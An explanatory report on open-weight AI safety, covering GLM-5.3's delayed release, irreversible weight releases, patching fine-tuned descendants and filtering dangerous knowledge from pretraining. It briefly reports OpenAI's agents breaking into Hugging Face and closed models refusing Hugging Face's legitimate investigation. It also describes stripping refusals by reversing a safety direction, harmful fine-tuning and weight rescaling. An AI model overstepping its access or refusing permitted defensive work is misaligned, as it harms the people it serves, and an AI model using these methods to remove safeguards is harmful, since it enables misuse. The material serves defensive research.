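Delaying a release is the closest a developer can come to a reliable recall, because a release can't be undone. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

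Z.ai had good reason to wait. It had made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known browser flaws into attacks. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, but they could not easily have added these abilities without Z.ai's training tasks and computing power.

Selected security partners tested the model during the delay. Z.ai described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training becomes part of the weights. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

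Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days earlier than planned, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, with one extra clause that applies above a $10 billion threshold. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested the model's safeguards (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, but tests of other open models have also found their refusals easy to remove.

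The delay may have helped defenders more than it made the model safer. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Repairing a flaw before attackers get the same tool is a lasting gain. But software makers often need weeks or months to write a fix and get users to install it, and the delay lasted only eleven days.

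### Could a developer release weights that expire?

A developer might want to publish weights that it can later switch off. The simplest approach is to have the software that runs Alder contact the developer's server and stop if the developer has withdrawn permission. But this check is in the software, not the weights, so a user can delete it or load the weights into a different program.

The developer could instead train Alder to work only when a prompt contains a secret password. To revoke access, the developer would have to change the password, which means changing the weights on machines it does not control. Fine-tuning would probably also remove the password requirement, as it removes refusals.

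Encryption gives the developer more control. The developer distributes Alder's weights scrambled and sends the key only to a protected area of a chip, which unscrambles and runs the model without letting the machine's owner read the weights. Suppose each key lasts 30 days. If the developer discovers a serious flaw, it stops issuing keys, and every copy stops working within 30 days, even if its holder would have ignored a recall notice.

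Under this scheme, users would lose much of what they want from open weights. They would need suitable chips and a regular connection to the developer. They couldn't inspect the weights, and could fine-tune them only in ways the developer allowed. In practice, this would be a hosted model running on the customer's hardware. The security would also have to hold on every machine, because one person who extracted the unscrambled weights could publish an ordinary copy that never expires. WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gemma and GLM-5.3 were all released as ordinary files, so they don't show how well such a scheme would survive a determined attack.

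### Why some users want weights that nobody can take back

According to the UK's AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, control who uses the model, or withdraw it. For a model with dangerous abilities, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

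The same institute counts permanence among the benefits. Users can depend on an open model because the provider can't alter or discontinue it, and they can run it without sending the provider any data. A hospital that has spent a year testing a model for use with patient records may not want the developer to replace it overnight, even with a version the developer considers safer. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 had no such protection when Anthropic suspended it for everyone in June 2026.

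Supporters of open weights gained a stronger example the following month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after getting refusals from leading closed models. Nvidia argued that defenders need to be able to inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta joined Nvidia in signing an open letter against a US ban on open weights, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. OpenAI and Google signed later.

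Closed models might have been just as useful to Hugging Face if their safeguards had recognised a legitimate investigator. The example therefore supports better access for defenders as well as open weights. But a company under attack can't wait for a provider to adjust its classifier, and it can use a downloaded model without the provider's permission.

The harm from irreversible releases is harder to document. Fasano and colleagues had GLM-5.3 try to write exploits for known browser flaws. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Yet as of 6 October, six weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

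It is encouraging, but only weak evidence of safety. An attacker who runs a private copy leaves no logs with a provider, and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, was used to help write a piece of malicious code. Six weeks is also short compared with the years the files will remain available.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open weights. He wants the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. The case for such testing is stronger for open models, because a missed flaw does more harm. Suppose a flaw in Alder leads to ten extra break-ins a month and the developer discovers it after two months. If Alder is only a hosted model, the developer can withdraw it after about 20 break-ins. If the weights are public and defenders need 18 months to close off the methods that Alder makes possible, the total is 180. A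 month of testing that found the flaw before release would therefore prevent about 20 break-ins if the model were hosted and 180 if it were open.

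## Do fixes reach models already fine-tuned from the original?

Fixing the original model doesn't change models already fine-tuned from it, because each has its own copy of the old weights. Researchers can carry a fix over to many of these models at once. In tests, this worked very well when a provider held all the copies, but the gains were small and uneven on models that strangers had published. Either way, someone has to install the fix on every fine-tuned model.

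### Why the old flaw stays

When the insurance firm fine-tuned Alder, its software loaded Alder's weights, changed them and saved the result as new files. If θ₀ is the original Alder and U is the change that the firm's training made, the firm now runs

D = θ₀ + U

The developer can publish a corrected version of Alder, θ₁, but D still contains θ₀. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who build on an open-weight model also inherit its flaws.

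Some descendants are easier to correct than others. Anyone can replace a compressed copy by compressing the corrected version the same way. People publish many descendants as adapters, which contain only a small add-on, so the user's software downloads the original separately. If Alder's developer puts the corrected weights at the old address, a fresh installation will combine the add-on with those. Someone should test that combination, because the add-on was trained on the old weights. Many installations also keep a saved copy of the original, so they may not get the correction.

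A fully fine-tuned model is the hardest case. The firm could repeat the fine-tuning on its claims records, starting from the corrected Alder, but it would need the old training data, computing time and someone who remembers how the first version was made.

### How many descendants are there?

For their paper *Safety Direction Adapter*, Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of a Japanese government research institute counted the derivatives of popular small models. In January 2026, Llama-3.2-1B had 845 fine-tuned versions, 617 adapters, 230 compressed versions and 25 merges on Hugging Face.

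Whole model families have far more descendants. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 on the site in August 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, and people were adding 180 to 210 a day. If Alibaba needed three weeks to fix a flaw that all Qwen models shared, people would add about 4,000 more descendants before the fix was ready. Alibaba gave Fortune (2026) a count of over 300,000, which is probably higher because it uses a different definition or includes other sites.

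Many of a model's descendants are made from other descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, so IBM would have no direct link to the makers of the other 128. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that models at least two steps from an original received 7% of all downloads.

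If each maker in such a chain had a 50% chance of adopting a fix and passing it on, a model four steps from the original would get the fix about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Documentation also gets worse along the chain. Laufer and colleagues found that a descendant's model card, the page that documents the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's. Around 30% of descendants' cards contain wording that indicates they were generated automatically.

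Old versions also stay in use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured requests made in the last quarter of 2025 to companies that host open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3/R1 received the most, with 32% of requests for the models shown, although DeepSeek had already released V3.1 and V3.2. A company that has tested its prompts and software with one version has a good reason to keep it. The data are a single snapshot, so they don't show how quickly users move on.

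People downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025, according to Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025). Such totals are rough, and Lambert and Brand (2026), who filtered unusual spikes out of the older data for *The ATOM Report*, counted only 476 million downloads for all Llama models up to March 2026. They also found that about a tenth of newly published derivative models were still based on Llama, although few Llama models had been released recently. People are therefore still building new models from weights that Meta published long ago.

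A developer could protect most users without reaching every descendant. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models on its site receive 49.6% of downloads, and that about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Alder's developer could start by writing to the makers of the few dozen most-used descendants. But a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, so a descendant with few downloads may still have many users.

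### Harmless training can weaken safety

A fine-tuned model can also have a problem that the original never had. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it comply with more harmful requests.

Han and Takahashi review several mechanisms that later studies proposed. In one, safety depends on the weights staying within a limited region, a "safety basin", and even a small change can move them out of it. In another, safety weakens more when the new training data resemble the data used for the original safety training. In a third, the new task and the safety behaviour sometimes require opposite changes to the same weights.

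Most of this research used descendants that the researchers had made themselves, but Han and Takahashi audited models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They collected 2,688 descendants of four small models and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety. Even among these, an automated check found only 147 cards that described any safety aim or measure. They then chose a varied set by hand, mostly from the better-documented models, so their averages don't represent Hugging Face as a whole.

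The main audit covered eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four descendants of Qwen3-1.7B. One of the eight was the version of Llama from before its instruction and safety training. The researchers ran 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts in total and scored each model from 0 to 100 on four axes:

- **Safety:** how often it avoids complying with harmful requests.
- **Cyber:** how often it avoids helping with hacking and similar misuse.
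- **Excess:** how often it answers harmless requests instead of refusing them.
- **General:** how accurately it answers questions on knowledge and reasoning.

The overall score is the average of the four. The table shows the difference in points between selected descendants and the original. A minus sign means the descendant is worse.

| Descendant | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
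| Llama, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 | −14.3 |
| Llama, for writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama, for step-by-step reasoning (Vikhr) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama, for assessing cyber threats (CyberXP) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 | +3.7 |
| **Average of the eight Llama models** | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 | −4.2 |
| Qwen, for competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 | −13.8 |
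| Qwen, for using software tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| **Average of the four Qwen models** | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 | −7.7 |

A descendant's purpose predicted its safety poorly. The fine-tuned Llama that lost the most safety had been trained on data meant to make models safer, while Vikhr became safer although its model card mentioned no safety work. The Qwen model for tool use gained the most safety, but it also refused many more harmless requests. An insurance firm that judged its copy of Alder by averages like these could easily overestimate or underestimate the copy's safety.

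The scores are noisy. Three language models judged each answer, and the researchers used the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22.4% of answers, while three judges choosing randomly between two verdicts would agree 25% of the time. The larger gaps in the table are therefore more informative than the averages, which differ by a few points between the descendants and the original.

### Adding the fix to a descendant

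The firm may be able to correct its model without repeating its training. Subtracting the old Alder from the corrected one gives a patch, which the firm can add to its own weights:

P = θ₁ − θ₀

D′ = D + λP

The number λ sets the strength of the patch. If λ is 1, then D′ = θ₁ + U, which is the corrected Alder plus the changes from the firm's training. A model four steps from Alder is still θ₀ plus a series of changes, so its holder can add P without waiting for the makers of the models in between to patch theirs.

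Suppose Alder had only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Alder, θ₀ | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Corrected Alder, θ₁ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Patch, P | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Firm's model, D | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Firm's model with patch, λ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The firm's training mostly changed the first weight, and the patch changes the other two, so the firm keeps what its model learned and gets nearly all of the fix.

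Another descendant might have weights of (0.50, −0.60, 0.10), because its maker's training pushed the second weight much further in the unsafe direction. Adding P gives (0.50, −0.30, 0.00), which leaves the second weight worse than in the old Alder. Raising it to 0.10 would take a λ of about 2.3, which would also push the third weight to −0.13, well past its target of 0. A stronger patch can therefore repair more of the safety but do more damage elsewhere. Real models have billions of weights, each affecting many behaviours, so nobody can calculate the right strength from the weights alone.

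The method also assumes that both models started from the same weights. If another company had trained a similar model from scratch, its second weight might have the function that Alder's first weight has. With weights of (−0.20, 0.50, 0.10), that model could behave just like the old Alder. Adding P would give (−0.20, 0.80, 0.00), which leaves the faulty weight unchanged and alters one that was working correctly. Han and Takahashi compared the internal patterns behind refusals in Llama and Qwen and found them almost unrelated (a cosine of about −0.05). A patch may not fully fit even a true descendant. The maker of one Qwen descendant had cut parts out of the model, so some of its tables no longer had the right shape and the researchers could apply only part of their patch.

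The best-known patches of this kind use a different subtraction. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, explain that the developer deliberately trains an unsafe copy of the original and computes

P = θ₀ − θ_unsafe

This patch moves a model away from unsafe behaviour and back towards the original's behaviour. It can restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, but it doesn't fix flaws that the original already had. Almost all the results below are about restoring lost refusals. They suggest that Alder's newly discovered flaw could be corrected in the same way, but they don't test this.

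### Seven ways to restore safety

Researchers have proposed several ways to reuse safety work done on the original model instead of repeating full safety training for each model fine-tuned from it.

| Method | What it does | Work for each descendant |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Adds the difference between the original and an unsafe copy | Add the patch at a chosen strength |
| EnchTable | Adds a similar safety patch, designed to be portable | Add the patch at a chosen strength |
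| SafetyLock | Pushes internal activity in a safe direction while the model runs | Load the direction and apply it during use |
| One-example patching | Trains the descendant briefly on a single safety example | A short training run |
| NeST | Retrains a few groups of neurons that it located in the original | A short training run |
| TRACE | Adds an adapter trained on simulated damage | Add the adapter |
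| Safety Direction Adapter | Adds an adapter calculated from the original's activity | Add the adapter |

TRACE tries to solve the problem of choosing a strength. Its developers fine-tune the original for one step on a mixture of harmful and harmless data. They then freeze the damaged model and train the adapter for one step, so that the two together refuse harmful requests but still do ordinary tasks. They repeat both steps, so the adapter has to keep working as the model becomes more damaged. TAR, the hardening method described earlier, also simulates attacks during training, but it changes the model that the developer releases, while TRACE trains an adapter to add after the damage.

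Li and colleagues compared TRACE with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. To simulate malicious customers, they fine-tuned the models on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples from three datasets. The figures are the share of safe answers on a separate test.

| Method | Llama, 100 | Llama, 500 | Llama, 1,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 500 | Qwen, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18% | 10% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
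| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| EnchTable | 100% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 21% | 4% |
| One-example patching | 100% | 67% | 13% | 36% | 53% | 2% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The older methods worked on the Llama model with the least harmful training and mostly failed on the others, much as the toy patch failed when the second weight had moved too far. With TRACE, accuracy on summarising, database queries and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched models. Those tasks don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they don't test whether TRACE makes a model refuse too much.

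When customers mixed harmful examples with ordinary task data, SafeDelta did about as well as TRACE or slightly better. SafeDelta adjusts the customer's own changes as well as adding a patch.

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large improvement, reducing the average attack success rate on ten descendants from 53.8% to 0.8%. The method finds neurons in the original that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, sorts them into groups with similar responses, and retrains only those groups in each descendant. Each descendant still has to be trained separately, but the search for neurons doesn't have to be repeated.

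TRACE and NeST are designed for a provider that hosts the fine-tuned models and lets customers reach them only through prompts. If Alder's developer offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it could add a TRACE patch to every customer's version, and nobody outside the company could remove it. Li and colleagues estimate that adding the patch takes about half a second per version.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

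The Safety Direction Adapter comes entirely from the safe original model in a family, so an organisation can use it on a descendant without knowing how that model was trained.

First, the researchers give the original model thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal activity just before it starts to answer each one. They average the activity for each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, v, which represents how the model's activity changes in response to a harmful request. The main results use a separate direction for each layer. For a small model, the procedure takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor.

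They then calculate a change for selected weight tables W in the original:

ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW)

The part in brackets measures how much of the table's output lies along the direction v. Adding ΔW to the original's table multiplies that part of the output by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the table's output for some input is (1, 2), and λ is 0.2. The output's strength along v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The patch adds 0.2 × 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.26, 0.35), so the output becomes about (1.26, 2.35) and its strength along v rises to 2.64. The same stored ΔW has roughly this effect on a descendant, whose table has changed.

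The table shows average scores for the small models in the audit.

| | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama descendants | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Original Qwen | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen descendants | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
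| With adapter | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

The Llama descendants had lost 4.2 points overall, and the adapter restored 2.3, or about 55%. For the Qwen descendants, it restored 2.8 of 7.7 points, or about 36%. The adapter made both groups safer on average than their original models, but they recovered less than half of the general ability they had lost and refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

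The averages also include some failures. The adapter lowered the overall scores of three of the eight Llama models by one to two points, including Vikhr and CyberXP, the two that had scored better than the original model before the adapter was added. Changing the harmless prompts used to calculate the direction turned Vikhr's loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. This suggests that better versions are possible, but also that someone with a fine-tuned model can't assume the standard adapter will help.

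The overall benefit nearly disappeared in larger models. For four descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter recovered about 10% of the overall loss. For four descendants of Qwen3.5-27B, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 7.6, and the overall score fell slightly. For demanding work, companies are more likely to run models of these sizes than models with 1 billion weights.

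Han and Takahashi also applied two rival methods to the same eight small Llama models. These are the changes from the unpatched scores:

| Method | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

SafetyLock's developers reported that it cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1% on models they had fine-tuned themselves. On other people's models, it improved safety by only a few points and made the models refuse many more harmless requests. RESTA did as well overall as the new adapter, although it failed against heavier harmful training in the TRACE tests. The choice between them depends partly on whether a model's holder cares more about preventing harmful answers or avoiding needless refusals.

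The adapter's safety lead is uncertain because it was measured by the same three judges. When the researchers used one judge at a time, the small models' safety gains sometimes disappeared or became losses. The researchers also calculated the directions from prompts in the same 15 test collections, though they scored the models on different prompts, so the results could be weaker for new kinds of harmful requests.

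### Someone has to install it

The firm has to hear about a patch, know which original its model came from, install the patch and test the result. Han and Takahashi advise organisations with strict safety requirements to measure each model with and without the adapter before deciding whether to release it. They found that how far a model's refusal direction had moved during fine-tuning only weakly predicted the adapter's effect, so the firm can't inspect the weights instead of running the tests.

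None of these patches can stop a hostile user who has a copy of the model, because that user can leave them out. Han and Takahashi say they don't claim robustness against someone with access to the weights, or against attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model. A hostile user can also reverse this patch. Setting λ to −1 removes everything the table writes in the direction v, which is essentially how people strip refusals from open models. In the example above, the output would become (−0.32, 0.24), with a strength of 0 along v.

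For this reason, the researchers plan to release the adapters in stages after reviewing the risk of misuse. But restricting access makes it harder to reach the small companies and hobbyists who run most of the lesser-known descendants, because the developer doesn't know who they are. The restriction may also achieve little, since anyone who has the safe original can calculate a similar direction in minutes.

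### Models that learned from another model's answers

Some models are trained on another model's text but contain none of its weights. Suppose a start-up sends Alder a million questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model may pick up Alder's habits, including flaws that show in those answers. But the patch P is a list of changes to Alder's weights, so it can't be applied to the start-up's model, which has different weights, perhaps in tables of different sizes.

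A model can get its weights from one model and learn from the answers of another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started with the weights of a small Qwen model, and DeepSeek then trained it on answers from its much larger R1. A patch calculated from that Qwen model could at least fit the distilled model's weights, but a patch for R1 could not. By January 2026, it had 608 fine-tuned versions, so a habit learned from R1's answers could have spread to hundreds of models that no patch for R1 would reach. The audit's Qwen model for competitive programming is similar. Its card lists a dataset with "claude-4.5-opus" in its name, which suggests that its maker used answers from a Claude model whose weights Anthropic has never published.

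Such links are also harder to trace. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues drew show fine-tuning, adapters, merges and compression, but not training on another model's answers. The only clue may be the name of a dataset, and a company that broke the provider's rules by collecting the answers has a reason to leave that name out.

Which flaws a model picks up from another model's answers probably depends on what those answers contain. If Alder flatters its users in ordinary conversation, a model trained on those conversations will probably learn to flatter too. A backdoor is less likely to pass to a model with unrelated weights if none of the million questions contains the trigger. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments are consistent with this, since a new model with random starting weights did not pick up the knowledge that its teacher had kept hidden.

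To correct the new model, the start-up could ask the fixed Alder the same questions, use its answers to replace the bad ones in the training data, and retrain. It could also put a guard in front of the model, which doesn't require knowing where the flaw came from. Alder's developer can help by publishing examples of the flaw and a test for it. These work on any model, unlike a weight patch, which works only on models built from Alder's weights.

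## Does keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining work better?

Filtering a dangerous subject out of a model's pretraining data makes the model much harder to retrain on that subject than suppressing the knowledge afterwards does. In the main experiment, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But filtering can't protect models that are already trained, and anyone can give a filtered model the missing text in a prompt or by fine-tuning.

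### Choosing what to leave out

Suppose Alder's developer wants a successor that knows ordinary biology but nothing about making viruses more dangerous. The pretraining text contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check by hand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to judge the flagged ones.

To make the list, the researchers used a language model to extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers that experts had linked to dangerous biology. The model then checked whether each term indicated biological risk on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

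The classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It reads each flagged document in pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores above a threshold.

The keyword list is broad enough to include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the papers it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. More than a third of the test documents were on target, a far higher share than on the web, so false alarms probably made up even more of the flagged documents in real use. With the classifier added at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of those the keyword list had flagged.

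Building the classifier and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training one model. If Alder's successor cost $200 million to train, a filter at the same rate would add about $1.7 million, which is cheap for a model the developer was going to train anyway. Using the filter to fix the existing Alder would mean retraining it, which would cost the full $200 million as well.

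### Filtered models compared with retrofitted ones

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more science and more examples of following instructions. The models differed only in how their training data was filtered. Where a filter removed text, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total.

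The strong filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the web stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the web stage, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless and removed only 4.96%.

For comparison, the researchers added circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text. They measured dangerous knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio, the biology test used in unlearning research. One was multiple choice and left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other was a completion test, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

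The scores below come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the baseline model. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
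| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

Before tampering, filtering worked no better than the retrofits. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training matched the strong filter on the completion test and beat it on multiple choice. General ability hardly changed in most cases, and the weak filter's apparent gain came mostly from one reading test. Based on these figures, a developer that only hosts its model has little reason to repeat pretraining with filtered data.

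A lighter filter, which removed only 0.94% of web documents and 2.02% in the final stage, lowered the average of the two biology scores by 6.0 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter. A developer could therefore keep most of the harmless biology and still get about 60% of the effect.

### Ten thousand steps of further training

The difference appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the forbidden subjects. Each run went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers did four runs on each model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained only an adapter.

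The filtered models resisted these attacks best. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen to a few hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage for filtering. The longest attack they found in comparable earlier research lasted 3,000 steps.

The contrast was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The insurance firm could therefore fine-tune a filtered Alder on its claims records without accidentally bringing back knowledge of dangerous viruses.

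10,000 steps is not a large obstacle to a deliberate attacker, since each run took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the attacker's harder task may be finding good training data. Even WMDP's fairly harmless questions and papers were expensive to put together, and a dangerous collection could be harder to assemble because it would require more expertise.

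It is unclear how much data an attacker needs. *Bergson* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how much each piece of training text contributes to a model's abilities. Its developers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from the same biology papers. They then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that seemed most useful. This raised the model's loss on the biology questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%. The model learned much of the material from a small part of the text, so an attacker who can identify that part might need far less data.

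Lack of knowledge doesn't guarantee slow learning, either. Rosati and colleagues showed this with the attention layers of the Deep Ignorance models. These layers relate each token to the others by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, the products stay the same. For example, 0.4 × 0.5 and 3.2 × 0.0625 both equal 0.2. The model gives the same answers, but fine-tuning affects it differently, because the effect of changing a query depends on the size of the key.

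After this rescaling, a short attack of 293 steps left the strongly filtered model 8.7 percentage points more accurate than the same attack did without it. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction, by a factor of 24, lowered its final accuracy by 17.3 points. So an attacker can make a model that lacks the knowledge learn it faster with almost no extra effort, and a model that already has the knowledge can look resistant. The attack used a very simple training algorithm, and algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight may be less sensitive to rescaling.

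### What the filter did not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone includes in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, all the defences failed.

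O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find a text with a search tool, its user could usually find the text too, so the model adds less to the danger. On a hosted service, this weakness can be useful, because a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only when a vetted researcher is using it.

The models were also small and fairly weak. Even the unfiltered one answered 52.8% of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size. None had the usual training to hold a conversation or follow instructions. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need in a laboratory.

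The experiment covered only one kind of knowledge. Dangerous biology consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, while rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's model, which had been trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than a model trained on unfiltered text, and examples in the prompt could more easily make it produce harmful responses. They suspect that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not tendencies.

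Adding false information did not help. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the final stage of training. The biology scores often went up, possibly because the false papers still made the models familiar with the field's vocabulary.

### Filtering parts of a document

A news story about a water-saving greenhouse might mention *E. coli* in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole story, but a token filter can hide just the sensitive words.

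Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two approaches on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to have truly dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medicine and keep biology. A classifier with 224 million parameters marked the medical tokens, and training then minimised

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

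Here yₜ is the t-th token, and p is the probability that the model assigns to it based on the tokens before it. mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In "the nurse will insert the catheter tomorrow", each token in "insert the catheter" would have an mₜ of 0, so the model would not learn to predict those tokens. They would still be part of its input when it predicts "tomorrow". A stricter version, token removal, also replaces them with a placeholder so that they never appear in the input.

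The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. With token removal, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse at biology, with no visible loss in other subjects. Their answers to users' ordinary health questions were often nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

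Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. This took about 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a common unlearning method. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments used different subjects, retrofits and measures of success, so the size of the advantage probably depends heavily on the setting. With every method, larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining.

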